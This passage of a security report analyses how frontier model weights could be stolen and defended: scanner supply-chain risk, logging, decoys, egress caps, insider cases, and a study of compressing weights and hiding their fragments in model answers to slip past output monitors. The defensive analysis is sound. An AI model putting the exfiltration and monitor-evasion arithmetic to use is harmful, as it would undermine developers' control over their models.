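CIS gives much higher figures for its Controls, which cover far more than cloud settings. In 2021, CIS said the Controls defend against about 86 percent of the techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the research organisation MITRE. *Center for Internet Security issues version 2.0 of ‘community defense model’* (Mitchell, 2021) reports that the 56 basic safeguards alone cover 86 percent of the techniques for insider misuse and 83 percent of those for targeted intrusions.

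CIS and RAND measure different things, so this only seems to contradict RAND, which does not expect a company to stop insiders until SL3. CIS listed techniques for each type of attack and checked which of its safeguards apply to them. It did not measure how many attacks fail. CIS says it counts a technique if a safeguard can mitigate or detect it. A log entry that records the theft of a model would therefore count as a defence, although the developer can't recall the copy.

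The counting also treats a technique as covered when a safeguard stops only some of the people who use it. For example, ATT&CK lists the use of valid accounts as a technique. Deleting old accounts and requiring a second proof of identity both help against it, but neither stops a researcher from copying a checkpoint with his own work account.

The percentage of techniques blocked is also not the probability of stopping a theft. Suppose a list contains 50 techniques and the safeguards fully block 43 of them, or 86 percent. If any of the other seven achieves the same result, an attacker can use it instead. The percentage can also understate the protection, because a theft usually takes several steps and blocking one of them may be enough to stop it.

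Another reason for caution is that the figures changed between versions of the model. Security Magazine reported that the basic group covered 100 percent of the techniques for insider misuse in the first version. The second version, which mapped techniques in finer detail, put coverage at 86 percent. The finer mapping alone could explain the 14-point drop. Tripwire adds that CIS lists some techniques that match none of its safeguards and others that nobody knows how to mitigate.

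CIS's *Cyber-Attack Defense* reports that 64 percent of the recommendations in its Windows 10 Benchmark relate to insider misuse. This figure is easy to confuse with the percentages above, but it doesn't measure how much insider misuse the recommendations prevent.

CIS's figures support its advice to start with the basic group. Across its five attack types, CIS found that the 56 basic safeguards, about a third of the total, cover 77 percent of the techniques, while all 153 cover 91 percent. The basic safeguards are a sensible start for a developer of frontier models, but the developer should not use the insider figure to judge whether the weights are safe from employees.

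### The scanner as a way in

A scanner needs to read settings throughout the organisation, and it often runs on machines that hold powerful credentials. In March 2026, attackers exploited this through Trivy, one of the two best scanners in Krieger and colleagues' test.

The attack on Trivy began in late February. On 1 March, Trivy's maintainers announced that someone had compromised the project's code repository, according to SecurityWeek's *Aqua’s Trivy Vulnerability Scanner Hit by Supply Chain Attack*. On 19 March, an attacker used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026). The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a component that runs Trivy automatically whenever a company builds its software, so companies that requested a version by one of those labels received a program that stole credentials.

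The European Commission was one of the victims. CERT-EU (2026), the security service of the EU institutions, reports that the Commission received the malicious version through normal software updates. On the same day, the attackers obtained an AWS key with management rights over other Commission accounts. They searched for more credentials and attached a new key to an existing user to avoid detection. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts on 24 March, five days later, and the Commission disabled the keys the next day. By then the attackers had taken about 340 gigabytes of data from its website hosting, 92 gigabytes when compressed. CERT-EU found no sign that they had moved into other accounts.

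CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the attackers got in through Trivy. It relies on strong circumstantial evidence, including the timing, the kind of credentials the attackers wanted and the Commission's use of the malicious version. Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) links the same group to attacks on KICS, the other top scanner in the Kubernetes test, and on LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to language models. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), the AI company Mercor was the first victim to confirm a breach in this campaign.

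The stolen data did not include model weights, but at 340 gigabytes it was not much smaller than a compressed copy of the 2-terabyte model, which takes up half a terabyte. The case also complicates Krieger and colleagues' advice to use several scanners, because each additional scanner finds more faults but also adds a supplier whose compromise could expose the company.

Several precautions reduce this risk without giving up the scanner:

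- **Let it read settings, not files.** AWS offers a ready-made policy for security audits that covers settings, and a broader read-only policy that also lets its holder open the files in buckets. The scanner should have the narrower one. An explicit denial on the weight buckets and their keys guards against someone choosing the wrong one.
- **Keep credentials away from code scans.** A scanner that reads Terraform source files needs no access to the cloud. The developer can run it on a machine without cloud credentials and block its connections to the internet.
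- **Fix the exact version.** CERT-EU recommends identifying automated components by the hash of their code, because anyone who controls a project can redirect a version label. Tools can find places where a company has not done this. In *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026), one called frizbee found 73 percent of them without a false alarm. The cost is that security updates no longer arrive automatically.
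- **Separate scanning from repair.** A program that repairs settings needs permission to change them, and an attacker who takes it over can open a path as easily as the program would have closed one. It should have its own role, limited to a few specific changes.

Even if a scanner cannot open files, its results need protection, because a ranked list of paths to the weights would save an intruder most of the work of finding one. The developer should store the results in an account that few people can read and delete old reports once someone has repaired the faults.

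An outside reviewer who keeps such results creates the same risk. Hu and Khurshid partly address this with a version of their tool that sees only part of the configuration and asks the customer individual questions about the rest. With up to 100 questions, it missed 27 percent of the synthetic cases, about as many as Cloudsplaining missed with access to the full configuration. It found both real cases within 60 questions.

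## Noticing a theft and slowing it down

A clean scan means that the settings match the developer's rules. It doesn't reveal whether someone is copying the weights at that moment, perhaps with permissions that the rules allow. To stop a copy under way, the developer has to notice it and cut the connection before the whole file has left. The defender wins this race if:

detection time + response time < removal time

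The removal time depends on the size of the file, how much the thief compresses it first and the usable bandwidth, meaning the data rate the thief can get for the stolen file:

removal time = file size ÷ (compression factor × usable bandwidth)

The 2-terabyte model has 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, removing it takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

| Usable bandwidth | Full 2 terabytes | Compressed tenfold |
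|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18.5 days |

In the Trivy attack, the European Commission's security centre received its first alerts five days after the attackers obtained an AWS key. In five days, a thief could copy out the 2-terabyte model more than twice at 100 megabits per second, but less than 3 percent of it at 1 megabit per second. Capital One took about four months to learn of its breach, long enough to copy out the compressed file even at the slowest rate in the table.

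The developer can limit how much a thief copies by detecting and stopping the theft sooner or by reducing the available bandwidth. Cutting detection and response time from five days to one hour has the same effect as cutting the bandwidth by a factor of 120.

### What the logs can show

Four kinds of record matter most for weights.

| Record | What it can show during a theft | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
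| Changes to settings | A new role, a looser bucket rule, an order to stop logging | A thief who uses existing permissions |
| Reads of stored files | Which identity read which file, and when | Weights that a server has already loaded into memory |
| Uses of keys | Requests to decrypt | Weights already in memory; individual files, if the storage service reuses one key for many |
| Network flows | How many bytes went from which machine to which address | What the bytes contained |

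Suppose a thief uses a researcher's stolen credentials at three in the morning to copy a model stored as 400 files. The read log shows 400 reads in a row, and the key log shows matching decryption requests. The flow log shows 2 terabytes going to an address that has never received data before. Researchers do work at night, so the reads and key requests prove little by themselves, but combined with the network flow they are good grounds for cutting the connection.

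A theft from an inference server may appear only in the network records. The server loaded the weights for a legitimate purpose, perhaps weeks earlier, so an intruder who copies them from its memory causes no new file read and no new use of the key. A developer can therefore miss the theft even if it logs every read of its buckets.

AWS does not record file reads unless the customer turns this on and pays for it. If inference servers load the 400 files 5,000 times a day, they produce 2 million read entries, while the bucket's settings may change a few times a month. The developer can keep the volume down by logging reads only for the weight buckets. At roughly one kilobyte per entry, these logs would take up 730 gigabytes a year, less than the model itself. The developer has to turn on logging before a theft happens, because nobody can reconstruct reads that AWS never recorded.

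### Protecting the logs

An administrator who steals a model from the storage account, or an intruder who has taken over that administrator's identity, will want to remove the evidence. The logs should therefore be kept in a separate account run by another team, where the storage administrators cannot change or delete them. RAND already asks for a "write-but-no-edit system" at SL2, which accepts new entries but lets nobody alter old ones, and at SL4 it requires hardware to protect the logs.

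A thief can also turn off logging so that no entries are made. An organisation-wide rule can deny everyone in the storage account permission to do this, and an alarm can go off when entries stop arriving. If a bucket's log normally records 2 million reads a day and suddenly records none, either the service is down or someone has turned off logging.

The developer should also keep its logs for a long time. Advanced intrusions often go unnoticed for years, so a company that deletes its logs after 90 days may learn of a theft but be unable to find out what the thief took.

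### Two thousand false alarms a day

Nobody can read 2 million entries a day, so a program has to select the suspicious ones. Suppose it wrongly flags only one harmless read in a thousand:

2,000,000 × 0.001 = 2,000 false alarms a day

Checking 2,000 false alarms a day at five minutes each takes 167 hours of work, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If one theft occurs in a year and the program flags all 400 reads involved, those 400 correct alarms are mixed with 730,000 false ones. About one alarm in 1,800 is real, and most analysts would stop looking closely after a few weeks. When an event is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, which is known as the base-rate problem.

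The developer could make the program less sensitive, at the risk of missing the theft. Changing what the program counts as an event usually helps more. The 2 million reads come from 5,000 loads of the whole model. If the program treats each load as one event and the error rate stays the same, it produces five false alarms a day, which one person can check in half an hour. The developer has to measure whether the rate does stay the same.

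Simple rules can also flag suspicious activity without statistical analysis, such as a read by an identity that is not on the approved list or a complete copy going to a machine that has no accelerators.

RAND's SL3 measures include anomaly detection, a search for departures from normal behaviour such as jumps in the amount of data, changes in traffic patterns, unusually long connections and large amounts of output that no human could read. They also require the developer to add up activity across all of a user's sessions, and across all users at a given time. Otherwise a thief could divide the copy among hundreds of accounts and stay below the threshold on each.

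*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that inference servers are in some ways easier to watch than office computers, because they do one job and produce output in a few known formats. It also points out that the load on these servers varies so much that normal swings could hide a thief's activity.

### Decoy files

A decoy avoids much of the base-rate problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it. The developer fills a file with random numbers, gives it a name and size like those of a real checkpoint, and puts it where an intruder would look. Any attempt to read it raises an alarm. The developer can also leave a false credential, such as an access key that opens nothing, in a configuration file, and the security team gets an alert when someone tries it.

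Some decoys will still cause false alarms. Backup programs open every file they find, and an AI agent told to summarise a folder may do the same. The developer can exempt the backup program by name but should investigate when an agent opens a decoy, since an agent that opens checkpoints it doesn't need probably has too much access.

A large decoy also delays the thief. Copying a fake 2-terabyte checkpoint filled with random numbers over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes 44 hours, and the security team gets an alert within the first minute.

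Decoys work best against intruders who are exploring. An employee who knows where the real model is will go straight to it, and an intruder who takes weights from an inference server's memory doesn't need to search the buckets. RAND includes decoys, which it calls honeypots, from SL3 on.

### From alarm to cut-off

An alarm alone does not stop a theft. Suppose the log entry takes five minutes to reach the logging account, an analyst takes 20 minutes to respond to the alarm and another 30 to find someone authorized to interrupt the service, and the cut-off takes five more. The response has then taken an hour, and a thief copying the weights at 10 gigabits per second would have finished more than half an hour before the cut-off.

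Companies rarely publish their response times. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained one security incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took model weights. That is fast compared with the cases above, but the 90 minutes started only when Anthropic learned of the incident. Over a 10-gigabit connection, 90 minutes is also long enough to transfer the 2-terabyte model three times.

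A quick alarm does little good if nobody acts on it, as when OpenAI's on-call staff let the agents' test continue before the Hugging Face attack. Companies should decide in advance who may shut down a research cluster at night, and that person shouldn't need to prove a theft first.

Automatic blocking is the fastest response, but a false alarm then interrupts legitimate work. A compromise is to slow the connection first. If a program reduces a suspicious transfer from 10 gigabits to 1 megabit per second, copying the full file out takes months, which gives the analyst time to investigate. If the alarm is false, the researcher's transfer is slow for a few hours instead of being blocked.

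The developer can also start responding before any copying begins. At SL3, RAND recommends that security staff review sensitive actions before they run.

Speed matters even more when the intruder is an AI agent, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company extended its "offline monitoring" to most internal use of its frontier agents. Such monitoring analyses activity after it has happened, so it can prevent a theft only if the weights take longer to leave than the analysis takes to run.

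### Capping what can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. Unlike detection, it doesn't depend on the developer recognising the thief. Even someone with valid credentials and control of every machine behind the cap can't send the weights out faster than the limit allows.

RAND's SL3 measures include a version for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights. They may send in as much code and data as they like, but the total output has to stay small, for example below 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. RAND gives 400 kilobytes per hour as an example. For the 2-terabyte model:

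400,000 bytes × 8,760 hours ≈ 3.5 gigabytes a year

RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will copy only 4 bits of each parameter, which here makes half a terabyte. The limit then lets out 0.7 percent of the file per year. (RAND describes this rate as about 100 bits per second, but 400 kilobytes per hour is about 110 *bytes* per second, eight times as much.)

The cap is generous for text. An hour's allowance holds about 100,000 tokens, far more than anyone can read in that time. But a single detailed chart could use up the whole allowance, and researchers who study a model's inner workings often need to save large tables of numbers. They would have to do more of their analysis on the systems behind the cap.

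As an alternative, RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher per month, with perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need about 42 years to remove the half-terabyte copy, but all 50 accounts together could do it in ten months. If an intruder might control many accounts, the developer therefore needs a cap on the combined total as well as individual quotas.

The cap also has to sit outside the machines that an intruder might take over. An intruder who gains administrator access to the inference server can turn off a limit set in its software. A separate network device is harder to reach, and at SL4 RAND requires hardware to enforce the limit. The draft standard for SL5 calls for a physical cap on bandwidth.

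Replication from one bucket to another bypasses the egress cap because the storage service moves the data over the provider's network rather than through the developer's network device. Limiting egress therefore also depends on the list of approved replication destinations described earlier.

Legitimate bulk transfers need an exception, because a new data centre can't wait 185 days for its copy of the model. A thief could also use an exception to take the weights quickly, so each one should cover a single approved destination and end when the transfer does.

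### How small a thief can make the weights

Compressing the weights cuts the time needed to remove them by the same factor, so a developer that sets a cap has to guess how much a thief can compress them. Compression for running models has to keep them fast, which limits it to about a factor of four. Brown and colleagues argue that a thief doesn't need to keep the model fast, and can shrink the file until the model barely works, send it out, and then repair it with additional training.

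They tested this on two small, freely available models and measured the result with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on general knowledge in which guessing scores about 25 percent. The compression factors assume that the original model uses 16 bits per parameter.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
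| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B (7 billion parameters) | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

The labels for low and high compression appear to be reversed in the paper's table, so the rows here follow the bits per parameter in its text.

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed by a factor of 14, which Brown and colleagues round up to 16. The repair took a billion tokens of training, around 0.01 percent of what the original model had needed. To check that the repair wasn't just teaching the model from scratch, they gave the same training to a model with random weights. It scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

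The model was damaged somewhat more than the exam score shows. Brown and colleagues also measured the model's error in predicting ordinary text, which rose from 3.28 to 3.69. This increase means the repaired model gives the correct next token a probability about a third lower than the original did.

The larger model did much worse. Compressed 11 times, it scored 48.5, less than the uncompressed small model, so a thief would have ended up with a worse model than one available for free. But the larger model had only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller one received, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss a thief could recover with more training.

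In the paper's summary, Brown and colleagues describe compression by 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", and in the text they suggest that a factor of 160 may be possible for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. The evidence for this is thin, because they lacked the computing resources to test what the compressed model could still do. They measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the original weights, and found small errors. If a factor of 160 held for the 2-terabyte model, the file would shrink to 12.5 gigabytes, and a thief could remove it in 28 hours at 1 megabit per second.

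A factor of ten seems a reasonable minimum for planning. In 2024, RAND likewise advised developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their size in memory. It also warned that in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network for each answer, a quarter of the weights may be enough for dangerous capabilities. Brown and colleagues assume instead that an incomplete copy is worth far less than a complete one. Until someone tests that assumption on a frontier model, the developer should aim to stop a transfer well before it finishes.

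### When the service itself sends terabytes

A research cluster can manage with very little outgoing data. A public service cannot, because its purpose is to send answers to customers. Suppose it produces a trillion tokens a day, at about 4 bytes each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 bytes = 4 terabytes a day

A day's output to customers is twice the size of the model, so a cap high enough to serve them would let a thief who took over the whole connection copy out the weights in 12 hours. In practice, the thief has to share the connection with customers, and with 1 percent of the output the theft would take 50 days, or five days if the weights were first compressed tenfold.

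The online essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* considers the most extreme form of the idea, a cap on total outgoing data so low that even an intruder who controls all the servers cannot get the weights out. Whether this works depends on how large the model is relative to the amount of data its servers have to send. The approach suits a big model with few users but not the service in the example, at least if the cap applies to the service as a whole. The essay adds that a looser limit can still be useful, because the thief then needs a substantial share of the outgoing bandwidth.

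The developer can slow a theft further by capping the outgoing data of each group of servers separately. If 1,000 groups, each with its own copy of the model, share the work equally, each sends 4 gigabytes a day. At that cap, a thief in control of one group would need 500 days to send out the full file and 50 for the compressed one, even if they used the group's entire allowance and left none for customers. This helps only if the thief can't take over the software that manages all the groups.

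Brown and colleagues worked out a thief's chances against such a service. In their scenario, the intruder already controls an inference server and can read the weights. The defender checks that all outgoing traffic looks like normal answers, so the intruder hides fragments of the weights inside answers to accounts that he has created. The number of days needed is:

T = M ÷ (C × E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits and C the compression factor. E is the amount of data each account receives per day, N the number of accounts, and s the share of each answer that can hold hidden data. If the defender has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, the thief succeeds with probability:

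(1 − p)ᵀ

The table applies these formulas to the paper's example, a 3.6-terabyte model that the thief compresses by a factor of 32. The thief uses 200,000 accounts and a tenth of each answer, the highest values the paper considers, and the daily chance of detection is the paper's 0.1 percent.

| What users receive | Days, full size | Days, compressed | Chance of success, full size | Chance of success, compressed |
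|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 | 188 | 0.2% | 83% |
| Text and images | 118 | 3.7 | 89% | 99.6% |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 | 0.2 | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

Compression matters most for a text service, where a thief would have no realistic chance without it but would probably succeed with it. If the service also sends images, the thief would probably succeed even without compression. If users also received half an hour of video a day, the thief would get the full-size model out in under four hours.

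These results depend heavily on an assumed detection rate. At 0.1 percent a day, the defender takes almost three years on average to notice that 200,000 accounts are carrying stolen data. At 5 percent a day, theft of the compressed weights from the text service would succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts, but theft from the service with images would still succeed 83 percent of the time. The paper acknowledges that its model ignores the greater risk of discovery when a thief works faster. The model also omits the computation needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines, which a defender might notice.

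A developer can produce images, voice or video on separate machines, which receive a short description from the servers that hold the language model's weights. Only a narrow connection then leads out of those servers, so an intruder there has roughly the bandwidth of the text service. Brown and colleagues recommend this separation. They also mention a proposal to compress the answers, which lets the developer set a lower cap for the same number of customers.

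### Defences in the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of changing the weights to protect them:

- **Making them harder to compress.** Additional training made the numbers less alike. The compressed file had to be only 3 to 10 percent larger for the same accuracy, which would add less than two days to a theft of 18.5 days.
- **Changing them at intervals.** The developer can rearrange the weights regularly in ways that leave the model's answers the same, so that fragments stolen on different days don't fit together. A thief can partly undo this. The researchers recovered a working layer of a model with little effort, although rebuilding the whole model seemed much harder.
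- **Marking them.** A watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights, in this case one that records when and where a particular copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could read all of it after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

Brown and colleagues consider the watermark the most promising option because it is cheap and effective. It doesn't slow the thief, but it helps the developer prove where a stolen copy came from and find the security gap, provided the developer can examine the copy. That would not be possible if a state ran the model in secret. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark, and repairing their smaller compressed model took about 800 times as much training as the mark had to survive in the test.

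### Anthropic's egress controls

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the environments that hold its model weights, one of more than 100 security measures for Claude Opus 4. The controls limit the rate of outgoing traffic, and security systems can block a transfer that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had otherwise substantially compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected.

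Anthropic was more cautious in its full report on these measures. It called the egress controls experimental, while most of the other measures, such as decoys and central logs with automated analysis, followed established practice. Anthropic was still working to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them, and it put state attackers and sophisticated insiders outside the scope of the whole programme. Brown and colleagues assume the kind of persistent, well-resourced attacker that Anthropic excluded.

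To limit outgoing data, the company first had to find out what was leaving its systems and why, and it says this also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Other developers could get the same benefit by measuring their traffic for a month before setting any cap.

Anthropic also saw the controls as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slows down work, and it planned to run some inference systems in isolation soon. These prototypes did not focus on physical security.

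Another project in the roadmap, inference verification, checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. A prototype now runs on live traffic. Anthropic says it aims to protect the integrity of the model's output, but the method could also help against theft, because an answer that contains hidden fragments of the weights differs from the one the model would have produced. Brown and colleagues cite research suggesting that verification makes such hiding harder. A related system that signs internal traffic has so far caught one harmless fault. The company also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027.

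The public roadmap gives no figures for the egress limits, and Anthropic has redacted parts of it to avoid helping attackers. The precaution is sensible, but without a bandwidth to put into the formula, outsiders cannot tell whether copying a Claude model out would take hours or years.

### Do rate limits work?

The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 had a "heated debate" about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful for preventing theft, with little effect on legitimate use. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

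Supporters and sceptics may disagree partly because they had different systems in mind. The supporters have the stronger case for a central store or a research cluster. At 400 kilobytes an hour, removing the 2-terabyte model would take more than five years even if it were compressed a hundredfold, and the legitimate output that has to fit under the cap is mostly text. The sceptics have the stronger case for a popular service that sends images and video, because a cap high enough for its customers also lets a thief send out a lot of data.

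Sceptics also object that a thief will find a way around the cap. The long list of routes that the developer has to close, from replication rules to exceptions for new data centres, supports this objection. Anthropic introduced the controls, which shows that a frontier developer considers them worthwhile, but it has published no test in which someone tried to get a model out past them. RAND's SL4 measures include such tests, both automated and manual, and a developer can run one safely with a dummy file the same size as the model weights.

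Rate limits also depend on models staying large, and RAND notes that they may stop working if much smaller models gain dangerous abilities. They do not protect research ideas, which can leak without a large transfer.

On present evidence, the developer should cap the stores and research clusters tightly, and treat the cap on a public service as a way to gain days for detection. The developer can calculate the limit from its own drills. If the security team needs five days to notice and stop a hidden transfer, and a thief might compress the 2-terabyte model by a factor of 30, then copying out the resulting 67 gigabytes must take more than five days. The bandwidth a thief could use must therefore stay below about 1.2 megabits per second, and a careful developer would allow only a fraction of that.

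All these calculations assume that the weights leave over a network. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude an insider who can copy the weights to a portable drive as fast as the drive allows.

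## Where people with legitimate access defeat the controls

An employee who is allowed to open the weight files can copy them to a portable drive without breaking any access rule. The researcher in the earlier example passed every check to reach a checkpoint of the 2-terabyte model. A researcher who planned to sell the files would pass the same checks, because access rules cover identity, action and circumstances but not intentions.

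Most of the other measures don't help against an insider with legitimate access either. A scanner finds no fault because every setting is correct, and the insider's entries in the read log look like normal research. A rule strict enough to stop the insider would also stop honest colleagues with the same task. The developer therefore has to change how people work with the weights and limit how much one person can do alone.

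### Four kinds of insider

| Who makes the request | How it happens | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious employee | Acts alone, for money, revenge or a cause | Tools that prevent copying, a second approver |
| A recruited or coerced employee | An outsider pays, persuades or threatens someone on the staff | The same, and a safe way to report an approach |
| A planted candidate | A state prepares someone before the company hires them | The same technical limits, since a well-prepared candidate may pass vetting |
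| An outsider using an employee's account | Steals a session or takes over a laptop | Strong sign-in, and approval from a second person on another device |

Recruiting employees is easier than many people assume. RAND points out that a recruiter can hide who they work for and invent a story that suits the employee. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may be told that the files will help slow it down. Someone else may believe they are being paid to try out a new product. Extortion can begin with a small favour, such as copying one file, which the recruiter then threatens to report. A company should therefore make it safe for employees to admit a minor lapse early.

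Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. Her recruiters appealed to her opposition to US policy in Central America. Technology companies are targets too. The Independent's *Arrest of Saudi for lying to FBI shows kingdom’s reach in US* reports that US prosecutors accused Saudi Arabia in 2019 of recruiting two Twitter employees to spy on thousands of accounts.

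A planted candidate takes longer to prepare, but many companies look for the same qualifications, so a state can train one before it has chosen a target. RAND also lists cases in which an investor uses its influence to obtain access or executives knowingly grant it. Controls that executives can override don't protect against these cases.

### Linwei Ding at Google

On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury deliberated for three hours. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

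Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department's list of stolen secrets does not include model weights.

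According to the March 2024 indictment, Ding avoided immediate detection by pasting material from Google's files into the Notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. A program that looks for known confidential files could miss the PDFs because each was a new file. He also worked slowly, averaging about six pages a day. The indictment also alleges that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China, so the door records showed him at work.

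Some of the clearest warning signs were outside Google's systems. By June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

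An egress limit would hardly have slowed Ding. As plain text, 2,000 pages take up roughly 6 megabytes, which would take 15 hours to transfer under RAND's cap of 400 kilobytes an hour. The 2-terabyte model is more than 300,000 times larger, so anyone who tried Ding's method with weights would need far more time or a much more conspicuous transfer.

Ding faces up to 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count.

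### The charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan

On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. No court has convicted him, and the following are allegations.

Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026) summarises the complaint. Around 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Investigators believe it had been there for two days. Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter the room and that cameras recorded him near it many times. He had allegedly asked an internal productivity tool about meeting rooms, calendars and executives' whereabouts. A chatbot account associated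 with his spouse contained questions about building and disguising a recorder.

OpenAI says it found a second recorder in a bag Alfozan had left at the office, according to Mediafax's *Anchetă FBI după o descoperire suspectă în sediul OpenAI*, which cites Politico. The company has since dismissed him. According to a court filing reported by The Indian Express, he used an AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The newspaper also reports that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI start-up in that country. His lawyers did not respond to its request for comment. The charge against him carries a maximum of five years in prison and does not accuse him of spying for a government.

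The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that OpenAI has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in a meeting room could capture research plans but not a 2-terabyte file. The case still matters for protecting weights because an internal AI tool can combine scattered facts about rooms, people and schedules into one answer. Such a tool should answer only from documents the user needs for their work. Its records can also help investigators, as the complaint shows.

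### Using the weights without copying them

At SL3, even authorised employees have to work with the weights through a restricted interface, software that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests three kinds of interface, with limits on how many people may use the more flexible ones.

| What the person can do | RAND's limit | What a disloyal person could still take |
|---|---|---|
| Use functions that the security team has reviewed | Training functions only for trusted researchers | Whatever the reviewers failed to foresee |
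| Run any code, with a cap on the output | 100 people | As much as fits under the cap |
| Run any code in a room without outside connections | 50 people | What they remember, write down or smuggle out |
| Make complete copies | 20 people | The whole model, if the other approvers agree |

Reviewed functions can support additional training as well as questions and answers. RAND proposes two that would let a researcher train a model further without opening its weight files. The first passes data forward through the model and returns the results of its final layer. The researcher works out how those results should change, and the second function carries the corrections backwards through the model.

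Reviewers have to consider what someone could do by calling a function many times. A function that returns a single weight per call would, at a million calls a second, return every weight in a one-trillion-weight model in less than 12 days. RAND also warns against letting researchers supply their own formula for scoring the model, because an engineer could write one that reveals the weights.

The isolated room gives researchers the most freedom, since people can't remember or write down much of a 2-terabyte file. The room's security depends on keeping electronic devices out, which RAND expects to become harder. Researchers also can't do this work from home.

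The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further and bans interactive coding, in which a researcher types commands and sees the results at once, on systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights. All code must pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs on them. This would make exploratory work much slower, because researchers often decide on the next command after seeing the last result.

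Restricted interfaces protect against all four kinds of insider. One kind is an outsider with a stolen account, who can do only what the account's owner could. As with the inference servers, the protection fails if the people it restricts can change the software.

### How many people need access

Suppose each person with access has a 1 percent chance per year of turning against the company, and each decides independently. The 1 percent is an assumption, not an estimate. The chance that at least one of *n* people turns is:

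1 − 0.99ⁿ

If one person could take the model alone, the annual risk of losing it would be 26 percent with 30 people who have access and 87 percent with 200. Reducing the group helps a lot, but 26 percent would still be far too high.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the company cuts access aggressively, for example to the low tens of people. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. The disagreement is partly about productivity. If only 30 people may run the research software that needs the full weights, everyone else has to wait for them, which slows research and may put the company behind its competitors.

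Keeping the group small can also help productivity, because staff without direct access don't need the frequent screening and close monitoring that access requires, and most can do their work through a running copy of the model. RAND thinks restricted interfaces can significantly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. That seems right, because the company can then set a separate limit for each kind of access. A hundred people who can take data out only very slowly may pose less risk than ten who can copy whole files.

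Reporting on OpenAI shows how hard it can be to restrict information in a research company. In a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with its practices said that employees had warned leaders and the board about lax security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Anyone with access to the main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some of the employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such a tense race.

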